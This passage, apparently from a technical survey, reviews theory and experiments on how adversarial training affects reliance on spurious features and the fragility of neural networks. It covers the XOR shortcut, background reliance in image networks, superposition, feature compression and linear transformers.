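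The analysis of the first two phases also holds when ζ is fixed, for example at 0.9. Later behavior in this case is known mainly from simulations. With 100 coordinates and enough conflicting examples, the XOR weights overtook the shortcut weights after about 500 steps, and the network eventually classified both groups perfectly. Some hidden units learned the XOR rule while others kept the shortcut.

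LaBonte and Muthukumar also prove a result for a simplified single unit. If the shortcut has reached its equilibrium and the XOR weight starts at w₀, the two weights become equal after about

log(√γ*/w₀) / (2ηζ(1 − ζ)γ*) steps, with γ* = log(ζ/(1 − ζ))

For w₀ = 0.01 and η = 0.05, this is about 250 steps at ζ = 0.9, 1,200 at ζ = 0.99 and 8,100 at ζ = 0.999. If full networks behave similarly, a fixed bias delays learning of the core feature but doesn't prevent it, much as early stopping leaves weight on the background in linear models.

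An earlier theorem in *Robust Learning with Progressive Data Expansion Against Spurious Correlation* (2023) also shows that a two-layer convolutional network learns the spurious feature quickly while its core weights barely change from their initial values.

### Perturbed and biased data together

The closest theorems on adversarial training do not model a feature that agrees with most labels. *On the Clean Generalization and Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2023) uses "spurious feature" to mean random noise specific to one example. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) analyses how perturbation size and the signal-to-noise ratio affect a two-layer vision transformer.

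Li and Li's theorems cover the case ζ = 1 if one of their two features is treated as spurious, because both features match every training label. If the background is the strong, sparse feature, adversarial training makes the network rely on the background, and ordinary training makes it rely on the bird. If the background is the weak, widespread feature, the roles are reversed. Adversarial training can therefore increase or decrease a trained two-layer network's reliance on the spurious feature, as Wang and colleagues found for linear classifiers. But the network can't learn from the training examples which feature is the core one, and the theorems don't cover any ζ below 1.

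The argument for the linear one-shot result does not extend to ζ < 1, because its first step moves every waterbird by the same vector. Under the XOR rule, for example, the inputs (1, −1) and (−1, 1) both have the label +1. An ℓ∞ attack on a network that computes this rule can move the first to (1 − ε, −1 + ε) and the second to (−1 + ε, 1 − ε). These perturbations are opposite, so no single shift can attack the whole class.

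Fixing the hidden features makes the calculation possible again. Suppose one feature computes the XOR rule, another passes on x₃, and adversarial training adjusts only their two output weights, under the linear loss with a cap on the length of the weight vector. An ℓ∞ attack lowers the two mean products from 1 and 2ζ − 1 to 1 − ε and 2ζ − 1 − ε. At ζ = 0.9 and ε = 0.5, the weight on the shortcut x₃ falls from 0.8 to 0.6 times the weight on the XOR feature. The same happens in a linear model when the spurious feature has the smaller mean product.

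That example assumes the network has already learned the XOR feature. Early in training, the same attack would reduce the gradient toward the shortcut but not remove it, and the gradient in the XOR direction would still be smaller by a factor of about √d. It is an open question whether adversarial training speeds up or delays learning the XOR rule.

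## What the results say about deep networks

An exactly solved model can disprove a general claim even if it doesn't resemble a deep network. The regression model of Moayeri and colleagues is a counterexample to the claim that making a model robust to attacks always makes it rely less on spurious features. The classification model of Wang and colleagues is a counterexample to the opposite claim, that perturbing the training data always increases this reliance. Neither result shows how often the reliance rises or falls in practice.

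Claims about real networks need more evidence. To show that a mechanism from a small model operates in a deep network, researchers have to change the supposed cause in the deep network and observe the effect. To test whether an effect has the predicted direction, they have to compare many networks that differ in little besides the supposed cause. To test a numerical prediction, they have to measure the small model's parameters, such as separability, independently of the result being predicted. Wang and Wang came closest with their accuracy curves for image networks, but they fitted two parameters to each curve and used no attacks.

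### Background reliance in twenty image networks

Moayeri and colleagues compared ordinary networks with twenty adversarially trained ones. The twenty were ResNet-18s and ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes, against ℓ2 or ℓ∞ attacks, with five budgets for each attack type.

One test used ImageNet-9, which sorts part of ImageNet into nine broad classes and pastes each object onto a new background. The background comes from either another picture of the same class or a random picture, and the background gap is the difference in accuracy between the two versions. Nine of the ten ℓ2 networks had a larger gap than the ordinary networks, but only five of the ten ℓ∞ networks did. Because adversarially trained networks are less accurate overall, the relative loss is more informative. With random backgrounds, the ordinary ResNet-50 lost 9.7% of its accuracy, while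 the ResNet-50 trained with an ℓ2 budget of 5 lost 18.9%.

For Waterbirds, the researchers trained only a new final layer for each network on the bird pictures. All ten ℓ2 networks and six of the ten ℓ∞ networks then had a larger accuracy gap between matching and conflicting backgrounds than the ordinary network of the same architecture. On both data sets, the gaps grew almost steadily with the budget.

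Two further tests added noise either to the object or to the rest of the picture and compared the losses in accuracy. ℓ2 training made networks relatively less sensitive to the object in both tests. ℓ∞ training did so on RIVAL10, which has ten classes, but not on Salient ImageNet-1M, which has 1,000. Moayeri and colleagues suggest that backgrounds act as smaller-scale features when there are more classes, because a smaller change makes a background typical of some other class. They did not measure this scale. They also mention that more varied data weaken the correlation between background and label, which would be enough by itself to explain the difference. In the two-feature regression model, an ℓ∞ attack increases reliance only if the product of correlation and scale exceeds 1.

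The last benchmark was ObjectNet, a set of photographs of household objects taken in people's homes. Adversarially trained networks lost more accuracy on it than their lower ImageNet accuracy would explain. They had no such extra loss on ImageNet-C, which corrupts whole images, for example by blurring them, but leaves the link between object and background intact. ImageNet-C is a useful control, but ObjectNet also changes the objects' rotation and the camera's viewpoint, so the extra loss may not come from backgrounds.

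The evidence that ℓ2 training increases background reliance is therefore fairly strong. For ℓ∞ training, the counts of five and six out of ten comparisons are close to an even split. All ten comparisons for each architecture use the same ordinary network as the baseline, so if that network is unusual, it could shift many of them at once.

It is less certain that the networks rely on backgrounds for the reason the theory gives. In the Waterbirds test, the networks were adversarially trained on ImageNet, and only the final layer was trained on the biased bird pictures. Adversarial training may instead have made the birds harder to separate in the networks' features. In Wang and Wang's clean-data model, this alone can lower accuracy far more on pictures where the bird and background conflict than on pictures where they match.

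In a smaller experiment, Moayeri and colleagues changed the supposed cause directly. They tinted CIFAR-10 pictures slightly red or green to indicate which half of the ten classes a picture belonged to, and varied how often the tint matched the class. A stronger correlation, which also held at test time, raised accuracy under attack by up to four times as much as it raised clean accuracy. The result supports one part of the regression argument, that a spurious feature can help a model withstand attacks as long as its correlation with the label lasts.

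### Unequal losses across classes

Xu and colleagues prove that, for two Gaussian classes, adversarial training raises the error on the harder class and lowers it on the easier one. Their experiments on CIFAR-10, where all classes are equally common, support only half of this result. They trained a version of ResNet-18 against ℓ∞ attacks that change each pixel value by up to 8/255 of its range.

| Class | Clean error, ordinary training | Clean error, adversarial training | Error under attack, adversarial training |
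|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 11.3% | 34.8% | 82.7% |
| Dog | 10.0% | 26.9% | 66.4% |
| Ship | 3.5% | 6.4% | 40.8% |
| Car | 1.8% | 6.1% | 34.3% |

Adversarial training widened the gap in error between cats and cars from 9.5 to 28.7 points, but it also multiplied both errors by a little more than three. Xu and colleagues ask whether the gap widens only because overall accuracy falls, and they built the Gaussian model to show that it can widen without such a fall. The results for these four classes don't rule out that lower accuracy explains the wider gap. The gap seems to be general, since the researchers saw similar results with another architecture, another data set, ℓ2 attacks and other methods of robust training.

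In the Gaussian model of Hu and colleagues, an attack that changes the direction of the best weights raises the error on every class, which can account for the rising error on cars. Xu and colleagues' model excludes this effect by giving all features the same mean. In a model with unequal means and unequal noise, both errors could rise and the gap could still widen. Hu and colleagues report experiments on real data that support their theory, and suggest that its implications may extend to nonlinear models.

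### A prediction that fails

For Gaussian classes with equal noise in all directions, ordinary training already finds the best classifier against ℓ2 attacks. Li and Li point out that this does not hold for deep networks, which ordinary training leaves fragile. In experiments by Xu and colleagues, ordinarily trained networks misclassified every attacked picture. The attack was an ℓ∞ attack, but the change it makes to a CIFAR-10 picture, which has 3,072 values, has a Euclidean length of at most 1.74. The best ℓ2 attack limited to that length would therefore do at least as much damage.

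Linear models can show the same fragility when their features have unequal noise. Suppose one feature has mean 1 and a noise standard deviation of 0.4, and another has mean 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.01. With unlimited data, the classifier that is most accurate on clean inputs relies almost entirely on the second feature and is nearly always right. An ℓ2 attack with ε = 0.3 reduces its accuracy to zero. A classifier that uses only the first feature is right on 99.4% of clean inputs and 96% of attacked ones.

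This example shows that a linear model can be as fragile as a deep network, but it does not show that deep networks are fragile for the same reason. To explain the fragility of deep networks, Li and Li use the two-layer convolutional model from the previous section, in which ordinary training favours a weak, widespread feature over a strong, sparse one. They report supporting experiments on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and house numbers.

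### Why the models may not transfer

In the linear models, the bird and the background are separate inputs, and training only sets their weights. A deep network has to learn such features from pixels, and adversarial training changes which features it learns. A theorem about weights on fixed features does not cover how features are learned.

The attack budget applies to pixels, while the network's final layer uses features constructed from them. How far an attack can move a feature depends on all the layers in between, so two features with the same scale in the final layer can differ greatly in how easily an attacker changes them. The linear conditions for ℓ∞ attacks compare features under the same budget for each coordinate, so they don't carry over directly to the final layer.

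Separability is difficult to measure. Wang and Wang need several versions of the data set to estimate it, and they assume that their Gaussian formula is correct. The features also change from step to step during adversarial training.

Results for the lazy regime don't fill this gap, because features stay nearly fixed in that regime. The most important effects here, such as a shortcut delaying the learning of the XOR rule or a fragile feature outgrowing a robust one, occur because hidden units change direction during training.

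Three lines of work try to bring the theory closer to deep networks. None studies a spurious feature, so they are more relevant to why networks are fragile than to whether adversarial training makes networks rely on backgrounds.

### Features that share directions

A network can represent more features than it has dimensions if the directions that represent them are not all perpendicular. Interpretability researchers call this superposition. A ResNet-18, for example, computes scores for 1,000 ImageNet classes from 512 numbers. When two features' directions are not perpendicular, activating one also changes the apparent strength of the other.

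Suppose five classes have directions spaced 72° apart in a plane, and an input has evidence of 1 for class 1 and none for the others. An ℓ2 attack of length 0.37 can make class 2's score equal to class 1's. The attack changes the evidence for classes 1 and 2 by only 0.14 each. It mostly raises the evidence for class 3, which lies next to class 2, and lowers the evidence for class 5, which lies next to class 1. Class 1 still has by far the most evidence. With five perpendicular directions, the attack would need a length of 0.71 and would make the evidence for classes 1 and 2 equal.

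*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026) proves which perturbation is the best attack on a linear network with such a bottleneck. The result is an application of the ℓ2 identity for linear classifiers. The paper also proves that two networks whose directions differ only by a rotation have the same best attacks, which would explain why attacks often transfer between networks.

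In small trained networks, gradient steps found attacks very close to the predicted ones, with cosine similarities between 0.92 and 0.97. When correlations in the training data forced all networks into nearly the same arrangement, 98% of attacks transferred from one network to another, compared with 5% for uncorrelated data. With as many dimensions as classes, none of 1,000 attempts produced a successful attack that left the correct label unchanged.

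Stevinson and colleagues then inserted a narrow layer before the output of vision transformers, a common type of image network. They measured how each successful attack affected the classes other than the original answer and the target, and compared this with the effect that the overlaps predict. On CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.89 when the narrow layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten. The two-dimensional networks were also much less accurate on clean pictures (59% against 89%). In networks without a narrow layer, a stronger penalty on the weights reduced the number of dimensions the networks effectively used from 29 to 6 and raised the correlation from 0.14 to 0.79.

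This is good evidence for a mechanism, because when the researchers changed the overlaps, the pattern of attacks changed too. But the correlation only describes the pattern of successful attacks and doesn't show how large they have to be. Attacks also succeed against the ten-dimensional networks, where the overlaps predict little of their pattern. Stevinson and colleagues therefore claim only that superposition is sufficient for fragility. The two-layer networks that average cluster centres are fragile even though they have more dimensions than they need, so a shortage of dimensions can't be the only cause.

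Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, go further and suggest that superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples. Their small network compressed 100 features into 20 hidden units and reconstructed them. When each feature was active more rarely, the network packed in more features and generally became more vulnerable, except for a dip in vulnerability where features paired up in opposite directions. Adversarial training reduced the packing. The paper explains these results with an informal argument, without a formal proof.

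Nobody can count the true features of a real network, so Gorton and Lewis measured superposition indirectly. They trained sparse autoencoders, which try to rebuild a network's activations from a few features at a time, on ResNet-18s with different degrees of robustness. The activations of more robust networks were easier to rebuild. Gorton and Lewis say they have no hypothesis for this other than reduced superposition. The linear models suggest another. Adversarial training can remove weak features altogether, and activations with fewer features might be easier to rebuild whether or not the remaining features overlap. The experiment also varies robustness and measures how easily activations can be rebuilt, so it can't show that superposition causes fragility in ResNets.

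### Feature compression

A classifier can also be fragile because it uses only a small part of the difference between classes. Gao, Lu and colleagues (2026) find in *Feature compression is the root cause of adversarial fragility in neural networks* that a neural network may withstand attacks only 1/√d times as large as the best possible classifier can, where d is the input dimension.

In the simplest theorem, each of d random Gaussian points in d dimensions is its own class. A linear network gives a score of 1 to the correct class and 0 to all others at every point. The weight vector for each class must then be perpendicular to the other d − 1 points, which leaves only one possible direction. A typical point has length √d but a component of only about 1 along that direction, and an attacker has to change only that component. With 10,000 dimensions, a perturbation of a few units changes the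 network's answer, while a classifier that picks the nearest training point withstands perturbations of length about 70.

Gao and colleagues prove a similar result for 2ᵈ points in two classes. Each point is a sum of d random vectors, each multiplied by +1 or −1, and the sign on the last vector is the label. The network must ignore the other d − 1 vectors, which again leaves only one direction for separating the classes.

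Much of this fragility comes from using examples that span every available dimension. If each point were a sum of only d/2 vectors, the part of the last vector perpendicular to the others would be about √(d/2) long. The shortest suitable weights would then keep at least about 71% of the best possible robustness, however large d is. The theorems also assume the network's outputs instead of deriving them from training. The multi-layer versions don't change this, because a linear network of any depth still computes a linear function.

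For nonlinear networks, the theorem applies only within a region small enough that each output is nearly linear. There, it bounds the required perturbation by the part of the difference between two points that lies along the network's gradients. The factor of 1/√d follows only if those gradients point in random directions, which Gao and colleagues assume but do not prove for trained networks.

The numerical tests are among the most exact in this literature, but they use very small problems. For trained linear networks with 12 inputs, the predicted robustness averaged 0.33 of the nominal optimum (the length of the last vector), and the measured value was 0.36. That average omits two of 20 accurate runs because their weights did not point in the predicted direction. In a separate set of ten runs, one network of this kind was about ten times as robust as predicted, so training can find other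 solutions that fit the data. One-hidden-layer ReLU networks with 12 inputs reached about 0.33 of the optimum by the local measure. Gao and colleagues also report agreement on networks trained on handwritten digits and ImageNet. This supports compression as a description of fragile networks, but the theorems do not establish that it is the root cause.

### Linear transformers

Transformers can learn a task from examples in their input without changing their parameters, which is called in-context learning. Theorists study linear transformers, a simplified version whose attention step has no nonlinearity. They ask whether adversarial training on many tasks makes a model robust on new tasks when the examples it receives are clean.

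*Adversarially Pretrained Transformers May Be Universally Robust In-Context Learners* (Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki, 2025) derives the best parameters for a single-layer transformer under ordinary training and under adversarial training with ℓ∞ attacks. Each training task has one strong feature and many weak ones, and the strong feature differs from task to task. The best parameters for ordinary training make the transformer weight all features equally. With a suitable perturbation budget, those for adversarial training make it weight each feature roughly in proportion to its mean in the examples, much like the mean-difference classifier.

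In an example with ten features of mean 1, 90 features of mean 0.1, and an attack with ε = 0.2, equal weights give an average score of 19, and the attack removes 20. Weights proportional to the means give an average score of 10.9, and the attack removes only 3.8. In a simulation with these feature scales, the ordinary transformer had 0% accuracy under attack, and the adversarially trained one had 95%.

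The theorems bound the average score under attack, but that average doesn't determine accuracy. They also show that if the attack in training is too strong, the best single-layer transformer always outputs zero, even though simple robust classifiers exist for all the training tasks. The attack strength at which this happens falls as the number of weak features grows. Kumano and colleagues measured accuracy under attack on real images for all pairs of classes. Adversarial training raised it from 4% to 72% for handwritten digits, but only from 21% to 34% for CIFAR-10.

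Kumano extended the theory in October 2026 to several layers and to accuracy itself, for ℓ2 attacks. All tasks have the same Gaussian means and noise, but each rotates the features at random. The best robust weights, (Σ + τI)⁻¹μ, are a combination of μ, Σμ, Σ²μ and so on, and each layer makes one more of these terms available. The transformer therefore needs at most one layer for each distinct noise variance among the directions that separate the classes.

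Kumano proves that, with enough layers, the adversarially trained transformer's error on new tasks approaches the lowest possible error as the numbers of training tasks and examples grow. The ordinary transformer's error stays above that level even with unlimited data, unless the attack budget is zero or there is only one such variance, which is the equal-noise case behind the failed prediction. These results describe the exact minimum of the training loss. Kumano's proof that gradient descent with infinitesimal steps reaches a robust solution covers only two layers and at most two variances, with most parameters fixed.

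For transformers with the usual nonlinear attention, the evidence is experimental. Kumano trained six-layer models on two-class tasks and tested them on classes absent from training. On Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, adversarial training raised accuracy under attack from 28% to 53% and lowered clean accuracy from 77% to 67%. On Caltech-256, another set of photographs, it raised accuracy under attack from 24% to 62% and lowered clean accuracy from 78% to 75%.

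The linear transformer is deep, but for any fixed set of examples its output is a linear function of the image it classifies. The theorems therefore show that a deep model can learn to choose a robust linear classifier. They don't cover networks that build nonlinear features from pixels, and settling the disagreement about spurious features would require results on those networks.
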